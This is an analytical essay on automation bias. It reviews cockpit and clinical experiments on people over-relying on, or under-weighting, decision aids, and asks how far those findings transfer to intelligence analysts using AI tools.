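# Applying medical and aviation findings on automation bias to intelligence analysis

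## What automation bias is and how analysts use machine aids

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Psychologists began documenting it in flight simulators in the early 1990s, and medical researchers later found it among doctors who use software to read scans and choose treatments. The term is now common in discussions of espionage and defence, because intelligence agencies are giving their analysts tools that search, sort, translate and write.

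US agencies are adopting AI quickly. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). His deputy, Michael Ellis, has said that the CIA is starting to use AI in its central task of working out what foreign countries plan and can do (OODA Loop, *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and aerial imagery, wants recruits with AI skills and is retraining its current staff (Novelly, 2026, *Want to join NGA?*). In the armed forces, the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Relying on one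 platform instead of many raises the chance of a shared error, a mistake that several reviewers or sensors make together because they depend on the same source.

Warnings that intelligence analysts will over-rely on machine aids rest mostly on evidence about pilots and doctors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) was written for readers in national security, yet its three case studies concern Tesla cars, Airbus and Boeing cockpits, and the crews of missile-defence systems. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) mentions on its first page a security analyst who has an AI assistant summarise reports, but the experiments it then discusses took place in a simulated cockpit and among radiologists reading mammograms. Using a finding from one kind of work to predict behaviour in another, which is called transfer, may well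 be justified here, but it needs an argument. That argument has to start from definitions of the terms and a description of analysts' daily work.

### The errors and their names

A decision aid is any system that flags, ranks, classifies, summarises or recommends while a person decides. A person who acts on wrong advice from the aid makes a commission error. For example, the software labels a fuel truck as a missile launcher, and the analyst reports a launcher. A person who misses something because the aid did not flag it makes an omission error. This happens if the software doesn't flag a launcher half in shadow and the analyst moves on to the next image without noticing it.

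Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only when the person had contrary evidence available. On their account, a pilot who obeys a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. An experimenter can easily meet this condition by planting the contrary reading on the instrument panel. It is much harder to establish inside an agency, where the report that contradicts the machine may sit in a database that the analyst has no clearance to open. In that case, the analyst's error is not automation bias.

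Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants. Suppose a detector misses enough launchers to justify rechecking one in five of the images it clears. An analyst who rechecks only one in fifty after watching it perform well for months is complacent, even during a week when the detector makes no mistakes.

People also err in the opposite direction, rejecting machine advice that is right. This is called algorithm aversion. For example, an analyst who saw the software mistake a grain silo for a missile canister last month might dismiss a correct flag today. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a study by an NGA researcher, found that people who rated themselves as experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Anyone who predicts that analysts will defer to machines has to account for this aversion too.

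Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person does not consult contrary evidence that is at hand. For example, an analyst accepts a machine summary without opening the three underlying reports, one of which contradicts it. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. This happens when the analyst reads the contradictory report but still accepts the summary, thinking that the report's contents are probably already reflected in it.

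The weak and strong forms correspond to two rival explanations. In the first, people use the machine's output as a shortcut to save mental effort, whatever they think of the machine. In the second, they trust the machine more than its record justifies. Either can produce the same wrong answer, but the remedies differ. Making checks easier or compulsory should help against the weak form but do little against the strong one, since the person has already seen the evidence. For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that add friction and push users to reflect before they accept the output.

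A case close to the strong form occurred in the 2003 Iraq war, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators had followed the system's automatic threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect.

The same paper describes two results from the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues that suggest which form to expect among analysts. When all the relevant data were in plain view, people who believed that computers make better decisions than humans were much more likely to follow bad advice. In later work, the link between that belief and commission errors was weak, and the researchers argued that attention and effort matter more when information is hard to obtain. Evidence in intelligence work is usually hard to obtain, which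 is a reason to expect the weak form more often among analysts, but this is only an inference from laboratory tasks.

Scholars also disagree about whether automation bias includes cases where people had no time to check the machine's output. During the Gaza war, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to produce lists of potential targets, and there is evidence that analysts often approved its output with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within seconds. Downey (2025) treats this as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues object that if the operators could not reasonably have verified anything, the killings are examples of wrongful use or malicious misuse. The distinction matters more for assigning blame than for prediction, because an agency that wants to know how many wrong names it will approve has to count hurried approvals too.

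### Words for how good an aid is

Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the aid and of the person judging. In cancer screening, a biopsy can supply it. For a satellite image, someone may have to visit the site.

An invented example illustrates the other terms. An agency has 1,000 images, and 10 of them show a missile launcher. The prevalence, the share of cases that contain the target, is 1%. The agency's software flags 9 of the 10 launchers, so its sensitivity, the share of targets that it flags, is 90%. It leaves 891 of the 990 images without launchers unflagged, so its specificity, the share of non-targets that it leaves unflagged, is also 90%. It misses 1 launcher and raises 99 false alarms, which makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 images, an aid error rate of 10%.

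The software has flagged 108 images, and 9 of them show a launcher. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real targets, is therefore about 8%. Although the aid is right nine times in ten overall, it is wrong about eleven of every twelve images it flags because launchers are rare. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a report by the main US scientific advisory body on research that could help intelligence analysis, states that when the target is rare, even a good AI system will probably produce many more false positives than true ones. Low prevalence is also familiar in medicine. The report puts the prevalence of breast cancer in North American screening at about 3 to 5 cases per 1,000 women.

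Prevalence and the aid error rate are separate quantities, but they are easy to confuse because people speak loosely of "rare events" in both cases. In the example, launchers appear in 1% of images and machine mistakes in 10%, and either figure could change without the other.

### What an intelligence analyst does

In *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2026, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin writes that decision-makers delegate to an intelligence service the job of observing events and making sense of them. A minister cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so the service recruits somebody who can. It also photographs missile sites from orbit and intercepts the messages of people plotting an attack.

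All of that is collection. Processing turns the collected material into something a person can use, such as a transcript, a translation or a sharpened image. Analysts then work out what it means, and reporting delivers their findings to whoever has to act on them. In practice, analysts return to earlier steps, repeat them and, under time pressure, skip some altogether, as the National Academies found. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), also in the CIA's journal, proposes dropping the sequence and running collection, analysis and dissemination at once, with people and AI systems exchanging information in real time.

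Most analysts have an "account", which may be as broad as China's Communist Party or as narrow as the daily movements of one terrorist leader. They keep a running list of questions about it. Every day they filter new material, read what remains, check whether it is new information and whether it conflicts with what they already had, and file it. They ask colleagues what they made of the embassy's latest cable. They also have to consider whether a report looks too good to be true, since somebody may have planted it. When they write, they coordinate the draft with other analysts and defend it against edits. In layered review, different people check the same judgment in succession before anyone acts on it.

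Filtering can cause omission errors even without AI. Analysts cannot read everything, so they often choose items by title or subject heading. The National Academies point out that whoever wrote the heading may have misjudged the content, in which case the analyst never opens the item.

Several scholars have compared analysts with medical diagnosticians because both face uncertainty, many interacting factors and high stakes. The comparison holds for part of the analyst's job. The National Academies use a scale from the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton that runs from puzzles through mysteries to complexities. A puzzle has an answer that somebody could in principle find. The answer to a mystery depends on events that have not happened yet. In a complexity, many actors respond to changing circumstances without repeating any established pattern. Whether a tumour is present is a puzzle, and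 so is whether a launcher stands behind a hangar. What a foreign leader will do next spring is a mystery, so no ground truth exists when the analyst writes, and a machine's forecast cannot yet be right or wrong.

### Four places where an aid comes in

The CIA has long followed machine learning. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) recalls that the agency once noted Soviet work on software that learned from examples to judge the severity of burns. The range of uses has changed since then. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, Vogel (2026) finds agencies using or considering AI at every level from the tactical to the strategic. Four uses show how much the human task can vary.

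Detecting objects in imagery is the analyst's task that most resembles medical work. The analyst, like the radiologist, searches a picture for something small and usually absent while software marks suspicious spots. Research on medical images separates misses where the expert's eye never reached the target from those where it passed over the target without stopping and those where the expert noticed something and wrongly dismissed it. The National Academies compare a missed tumour to a missed missile site and see "every reason to believe" that the same human limits cause errors in intelligence analysis. That is reasonable, but the studies they cite for it are medical. The task also becomes less like radiology as its scope grows. *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (Vance, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NGA asked companies for AI that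 would detect geographic change across the whole world. A radiologist looks for a short list of diseases in one part of the body, whereas a change detector can flag a new building whether it is a barracks or a school, and the analyst must still work out which flags matter.

Software also ranks intercepted messages for analysts, who read from the top. Much of this work is secret, and the National Academies could describe the filtering only in general terms. A pilot can check the altimeter when the autopilot gives no warning, but an analyst has nothing similar to check when the software ranks a message 40,000th, because the contrary evidence is the unread message itself. It is doubtful that this message counts as evidence "at hand", so missing it may fall outside the strict definition of automation bias even though it does the same harm. Aversion to the software is also a risk. The National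 Academies imagine a system that finds a valuable link between two activities but includes it in a list with 100 spurious ones, which analysts might then disregard.

A language model used for summarising and drafting produces prose, unlike a scan or a gauge. Prose has no flagged and unflagged cases, so sensitivity and specificity can't be measured until someone decides what the summary should have contained. A commission error might be a sentence that the underlying reports do not support, and an omission error might be a caveat that the model dropped without anyone noticing. The closest medical equivalent is software that suggests a list of possible diagnoses, on which doctors tend to anchor. Drafting does suit the study of automation bias in one way, because the source reports are usually available and an observer could record who opens them. Ujasusi's *CIA’s First Fully AI-Written Intelligence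 Report*, a newsletter article and a weaker source than the others, describes plans for AI "coworkers" that draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, while human analysts keep the final sign-off.

Writers in *Studies in Intelligence* disagree about what the danger is. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, fears that the agencies will become obsolete before they realize it unless they change radically. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, fears that platforms that reward speed and easy reading will slowly make deep understanding harder to sustain. Edmondson adds that these pressures seldom show up as an immediate error. If that is right, the standard experiment on automation bias, which gives people wrong advice and counts how many follow it, would not detect the problem.

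Warning of attack involves two different jobs. One resembles monitoring a gauge, because a crew responds to an alarm that sounds when sensors detect a missile launch or an approaching aircraft. The case for applying cockpit findings is strongest here, and the Patriot crews of 2003 did this kind of work. The other job is to warn of a coup or a terrorist plot from scattered political signs. Engineers can test how often a launch detector fails, since it measures a physical quantity. Software that scores a country's risk of a coup relies on indicators that somebody chose, and coups are too rare to show quickly whether those indicators are good. If a tested launch detector stays silent, that is decent evidence that nobody has launched anything, but a low coup score may only mean that the plotters are doing something the indicators do not cover.

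## What the cockpit and clinical experiments found

In most experiments on automation bias, researchers give people a task and a decision aid, warn them that the aid is good but imperfect, make it fail a few times, and count how many of the failures people catch. The count depends on how often the aid fails and on what the researchers compare the failures with, but people who cite the result in other fields tend to leave out both details.

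### Students and pilots in simulators

In the best-documented cockpit experiment, 80 undergraduates, none of them pilots, flew a simple simulation on a desktop computer. Skitka describes the study in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges for readings in the red, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, and the other half had only the instruments.

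The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at another six, so its error rate was 12%. The students who used it knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Even so, they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 of them (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses in six leaves 59%.) When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

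The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the others. They got about 11 more correct on the 88 events where the aid was right, about 2 fewer where it was silent, and about 4 fewer where its instructions were wrong, for a net gain of about 5. Each event where the aid was right added about 0.13 of a correct response, and each event where it failed subtracted about 0.52. At those rates, the aid would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. This assumes that people would treat a worse aid in the same way, which they might not.

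Excessive trust does not explain these errors well. On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on the aid despite underrating it, which looks more like saving effort than trusting computers too much. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Telling people they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or adding a second crew member. Teaching people about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors. They followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But the lesson did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because knowing about the bias makes people check the instructions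 they receive, and they receive none when the aid misses an event.

One weakness of the experiment is that its participants were students earning course credit, who faced no real danger if they missed a gauge. They were also very busy, with an event about every 40 seconds on top of the steering. Skitka concluded that the bias is unique to automated settings, but the comparison group had no adviser of any kind, so the experiment could not show whether a human adviser who sometimes failed would have had the same effect. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that made this comparison. Doctors received the same incorrect advice, which the researchers attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. At least part of automation bias may therefore be a general weakness in how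 people take advice.

Automation misled professional pilots as well as students. In a 1990s experiment reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested about 25 pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays in place of dials. The pilots flew alone in a simulator whose automation sometimes failed. During the flight they received a message that an engine was on fire, although the other instruments showed no sign of it. Most shut the engine down, even though, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Afterwards, pilots tended to "remember" signs of trouble that the simulator had never displayed, so asking people how they reached a decision is a poor way to find out whether they checked the automation.

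Mosier and colleagues also told some of the pilots that they would have to answer for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

The fire warning is a memorable example but a weak measure of bias. An airliner can fly with one engine shut down, but an engine fire that the crew ignores can destroy it, so a pilot who thinks the warning is probably false may still be right to obey it. Calling the shutdown an error of judgment requires knowing how much time the pilot had to check and what the consequences of each mistake would have been. With a single scenario and so few pilots, the result shows that professionals can follow a false alarm against the evidence, but not how often they would do so in other settings.

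Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how monitoring changes over time. Forty people flew a desktop simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while a program watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some people the program caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

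After about 20 minutes, people whose program had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its misses than people whose program varied. Some people in the constant condition had a poor program, so good performance by the program can't fully explain the difference. Changing the reliability every few minutes seems to keep people watching. But when the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, people caught the misses very efficiently and the program's reliability made no difference, so complacency in this experiment required other tasks as well as constant reliability.

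Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from missed malfunctions rather than measuring it directly. Someone who is steering, managing fuel and watching the gauges as a backup to a program could divide attention sensibly among the three tasks and still miss some failures. To separate complacency from sensible neglect, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have looked at the gauges and count how often they did.

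### Doctors who follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a rating for every image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 (30%) were wrong.

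When the system's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 19.8% of images, moderately experienced ones for 24.8% and very experienced ones for 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the system when it rated a breast as more suspicious than it was.

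The 80% is the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, not their unaided accuracy, so the gap between 80% and 20% combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists also made the opposite error. Anyone who gave the wrong rating when the suggestion was right must have rejected the suggestion, so the group that followed so much bad advice also rejected about one correct suggestion in five. Copying every suggestion on the 40 test images would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored roughly 62% because they both followed wrong suggestions and rejected correct ones.

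Sánchez points out that the 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not how many cancers they would miss in a real screening programme.

A larger experiment involved some of the same researchers, so it is not an independent check. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammography cases, with a separate AI suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions (27%) were wrong. To test whether explanations would help, the researchers let some participants open a heatmap of the suspicious area, let others also see the features that had supposedly produced the suggestion, and showed the rest only the suggestion. In a parallel study, participants first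 watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. Neither the explanations nor the videos did much to weaken the influence of the suggestions, right or wrong.

A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps in that study by hand, so the explanations were as artificial as the suggestions. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a real model that had performed well in the laboratory but did badly on images from a hospital. They recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, and each participant judged three X-ray examinations drawn at random from a set of 21. The model was wrong on nine of the 21 (43%). Participants gave their own answer first, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the model's verdict with a percentage for its confidence.

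After seeing the verdict, students reported changing their minds 32.7% of the time and qualified radiographers 19.3%. When the model was right, average accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, but the paper reports no significant effect for these cases. The heatmap alone made people less accurate on examinations that contained an injury or disease. Trust fell in both groups during the study, which was appropriate because the model performed poorly.

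Rainey and colleagues collected these data in 2021 and published the results in 2025. About 43% of the participants used a mobile phone, and their accuracy before any AI help was only 52% on a question with two possible answers. People who are close to guessing have little reason to keep their own answer and little accuracy to lose.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists read 112 mammography examinations without AI. Four weeks later they reread them with a commercial AI product's output and their own first ratings in front of them. They changed 9.7% of 2,230 ratings. The share of suspicious breasts they recognised, judged against a consensus of two experts, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. But no group reread the images without AI, so part of the improvement may have come from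 seeing the images twice. Expert consensus is also a weaker ground truth than a biopsy.

In the studies by Rainey and colleagues and by Cîrlig and colleagues, people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. That may be one reason the machine influenced them less than it seems to have influenced the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier research that fits this explanation, in which poor detection software was more likely to mislead radiologists if they could see its output from the start than if they consulted it after their own reading. However, the tasks and the quality of the advice also differed, and none of these experiments isolated the effect of answering first.

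### The 26% estimate

People often summarize all of this research with a single figure, a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision when a decision aid gives wrong advice. Later papers credit the figure to different sources, but it comes from a 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, published before deep learning came into clinical use. They pooled studies that compared clinicians who had an erring decision aid with clinicians who had none, and found a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

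A risk ratio multiplies the existing risk. If unaided doctors get 20% of cases wrong, a ratio of 1.26 implies that they would get about 25% wrong with bad advice. On harder cases, where unaided doctors get 50% wrong, it implies 63%. The estimate does not mean that 26% of people follow bad advice, or that accuracy falls by 26 percentage points. Applying it to a new kind of work requires knowing how often people make mistakes in that work without the aid.

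It also looks small beside the mammography result, in which the share of wrong ratings by inexperienced readers rose about fourfold, from 20% to 80%. Part of the difference arises because the pooled studies compared wrong advice with no advice, while Dratsch and colleagues compared it with correct advice, which produces a larger gap whenever correct advice helps. The two numbers measure different effects, so they cannot be used as the lower and upper ends of a single range.

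### Language models and the doctors who consult them

Language models have extended automation bias to more open-ended medical work. A doctor who reads a case history has to think of possible diagnoses, weigh them and plan what to do, and a chatbot can offer fluent answers for every step. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the ones who received unaltered suggestions.

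The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. It does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make wrong advice harmless. As in the mammography experiment, though, the comparison group also had an AI, so some of the difference could come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from the influence of bad advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes another study in which 223 health professionals completed a simulated diagnostic task. Wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved without help. This comparison with unaided accuracy is better evidence of harm, because it means the advice led some people away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

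A large language model can also far outperform doctors yet help them little when they use it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez calls the most rigorous of its kind, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. All had the usual reference tools, and half also had GPT-4, an OpenAI model that later systems have overtaken. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have scored much higher if they had deferred to it as people who warn about automation bias expect.

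Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial tested none of these explanations. Only the last is algorithm aversion. A doctor who never asks the right question, for example, gets no good advice from the model to reject.

### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

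In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz had professional radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-rays either alone or with an AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The clinical history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though they contained useful information.

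The economists compared each estimate with the one an ideal reasoner would have reached from the same evidence. In an invented example, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is six times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. A radiologist who moves only to 35% has given the AI too little weight.

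The 60% figure rests on a strong assumption, that the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's. If the AI reacted to the same shadow that the radiologist had already noticed, the 20% estimate already reflects some of the AI's evidence, and the right answer is below 60%. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists underweighted the AI's information relative to their own and also failed to allow for this overlap. When the radiologist and the AI agree, underweighting makes the radiologist adjust too little, while ignoring the overlap makes the agreement seem more convincing than it is. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist or to the AI than to have them work on it together.

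This can be consistent with the experiments with planted errors. Anyone who gives a machine's advice any weight will do worse when the advice is wrong. A radiologist could give the AI half the weight it deserves and still make some mistakes by following it. A fall in accuracy under wrong advice therefore doesn't prove that people rely on the aid too much. To show that, a researcher also has to look at how people respond to correct advice, or work out how much weight the aid deserved.

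Skitka's experiment passes that test. The gauges were infallible and the students knew it, so following an instruction that contradicted them was clearly a mistake. The radiologists in the mammography experiment instead had an ambiguous image and a system that had been right ten times out of ten, so it would have been odd to ignore the system. It is hard to say how far they went beyond reasonable reliance.

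Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists express their findings as numerical probabilities, which radiologists do not normally do, so some of the apparent underweighting could come from unfamiliarity with the format. Still, the study is the best evidence against assuming that experts defer by default.

### What holds across both fields

Failing aids have had this effect on both students and professionals, in tasks that used gauges, images or written cases, and with machines ranging from a 1990s flight monitor to a language model. Telling people that the machine can fail does not remove the effect. Both kinds of error occur in medicine as well as aviation, since breast-screening readers in a small eye-tracking study became worse at finding cancers that the AI had failed to mark. In both fields, a good aid can also help more than it harms. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which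 Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists.

These experiments are less useful for estimating the size of the effect, because researchers chose most of the aids' error rates and made failures frequent. Rare failures would have required far more participants. There is less evidence from ordinary practice, and it suggests milder effects. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, made by software that reads electrocardiograms. Those errors were serious, because some patients received drugs they did not need, but clinicians caught the other three-quarters.

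*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. The researchers used a classifier to try to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and it did little better than chance. They took this as strong evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because the researchers did not plant errors to see whether doctors would accept them. When an assessment is correct, a doctor who copies it without thinking may write the same note as one who considers it and agrees.

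Experience does not have a consistent effect either. It partly protected radiologists, and qualified radiographers changed their minds less often than students did. But Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss failures that the automation did not announce. One possible reason is that senior radiologists in these studies had spent years reading images, mostly without AI, and could use that skill to check an unfamiliar system, while experienced airline pilots had also spent years watching automation work.

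## How to tell whether a finding carries over to another kind of work

The effect of automation bias is the difference between how often people err on cases where the aid is wrong and how often they would err on the same cases without it. Saying that automation bias "applies" to intelligence analysts could mean that it occurs among them, that a failing aid pushes their answers in the same direction as it pushed those of pilots and radiologists, or that it does so by the same amount. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

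The direction of the effect is worth checking because it could reverse. An analyst who distrusts the software might examine every flagged image so carefully that, when the software raises a false alarm, the analyst makes fewer errors than an unaided colleague would. The software's mistakes would then improve the analyst's answers instead of making them worse.

Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, distinguish two ways a finding can carry over to another setting. It has exact external validity if an identical experiment there would produce an effect of the same size. It has sign-congruent external validity if the effect would at least have the same sign, positive or negative. Exact external validity implies sign-congruent external validity, but effects with the same sign can differ in size.

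Knowing the direction of the bias is enough to justify a general warning to analysts, but deciding whether they should use an aid also requires knowing how large the bias is. The aid in Skitka's flight simulation would have stopped helping the students once it failed on about one event in five. If analysts gained as much from correct advice but lost only half as much from each failure, the same aid would help them until it failed on about one event in three. An aid that failed on a quarter of events would therefore harm the students but help the analysts, even though the bias had the same direction in both groups.

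Development economics suggests that both the direction and the size of an effect are hard to predict in a new setting. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that the effects of development programmes varied widely between evaluations. Collins, in *Generalisability*, summarises the results, which come from 635 papers. One study predicted the sign of another 61% of the time, and predictions of size were typically off by about two and a half times the effect itself. Findings about human attention may well generalise better than findings about anti-poverty programmes. Vivalt could also explain an appreciable part of the variation by taking the studies' characteristics into account, which is a reason to ask what conditions produced a result before applying it to another kind of work.

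The size of the effect varies even within breast screening. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice among inexperienced radiologists, and 37 points lower among very experienced ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 points, from 71% to 39%, when the AI missed cancers. The first experiment counted all wrong ratings and the second counted missed cancers, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the second study's readers were less biased. Slough and Tyson show that a difference between two studies' results is evidence of a difference between their settings only if the studies make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way. Adding more mismatched studies reduces random error but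 makes the mismatch a bigger problem.

### A formula for moving a result to a new setting

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines transportability as a "license to transfer" experimental results to a population that researchers can only observe. Intelligence analysts are such a population if their agency won't let outsiders plant errors in its software. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to list threats to generalisation, which makes them look prudent, and rarely state the assumptions that would justify it. The remark that analysts "may differ" from pilots, for example, is almost certainly true, but an agency can't use it to calculate how a finding about pilots would apply to analysts.

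Their simplest example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older, so the average effect there may differ. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can keep the effect for each age group and replace the Los Angeles age shares with New York's:

effect in the new setting = sum over groups z of (effect found in group z × share of group z in the new setting)

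In the paper's notation, this is P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), where x is the treatment the experimenter imposes, y is the outcome, the sum is over the values of z, and the asterisk marks the new city.

The formula is valid only if z includes every difference between the two settings that alters the effect. If diet changes how the treatment works and New Yorkers eat differently from Angelenos of the same age, then z has to include diet as well as age. Other differences don't matter. For example, z can leave out the fact that New Yorkers might seek the treatment more often, because the trial assigned the treatment at random.

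The mammography experiment provides numbers for an example: accuracy under wrong advice was 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%, in order of experience. Suppose that another hospital wants to know how its own radiologists would do with the same images and the same wrong advice, and that 20% of them are inexperienced, 30% moderately experienced and 50% very experienced. The sum is

0.20 × 19.8 + 0.30 × 24.8 + 0.50 × 45.5 = 34.2%.

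A hospital with equal numbers in each group would get 30.0%. Applying the same weights to the accuracy with correct advice gives 81.5% for the first hospital and 81.1% for the second, so replacing right advice with wrong advice would lower their accuracy by about 47 and 51 percentage points. These drops are still not the effect defined at the start of this section, because the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. The estimates are also rough, because the experiment had only 27 radiologists across its three groups and the very experienced group has half the weight in the first hospital's figure.

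Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple formula is wrong when the treatment affects z, and that the weights then have to be the shares that would exist after the treatment. Trust in the software is one such characteristic, because using the software changes how much people trust it. If an agency surveyed its analysts' trust before installing an aid and weighted the results accordingly, those weights might no longer match its workforce six months later.

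### Why the sum fails for analysts

If half of an agency's analysts were veterans, the same formula would again give 34.2%, but there would be little reason to believe that figure, even if the analysts were also searching images.

Experience may mean something different in an intelligence agency. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a version of their example in which researchers record language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't change the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill will tend to differ in age, and so will respond differently to the treatment. Years of experience could mislead in the same way. The ability to judge an image independently is presumably what protects a radiologist from bad advice, and years on the job are only a sign of that ability.

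Suppose that readers with this ability get 50% of images right when given wrong advice, and readers without it get 20%. The experiment's results would then fit a profession in which almost none of the inexperienced, 16% of the moderately experienced and 85% of the very experienced had the ability. If only 30% of veteran analysts acquire it, because analysts seldom learn whether they were right, veterans would get 29% right instead of 45.5%, and the agency's total would fall from 34.2% to 25.9%. The ability figures are invented, but they show how a correct calculation can give a wrong answer when "very experienced" describes different people in the two professions.

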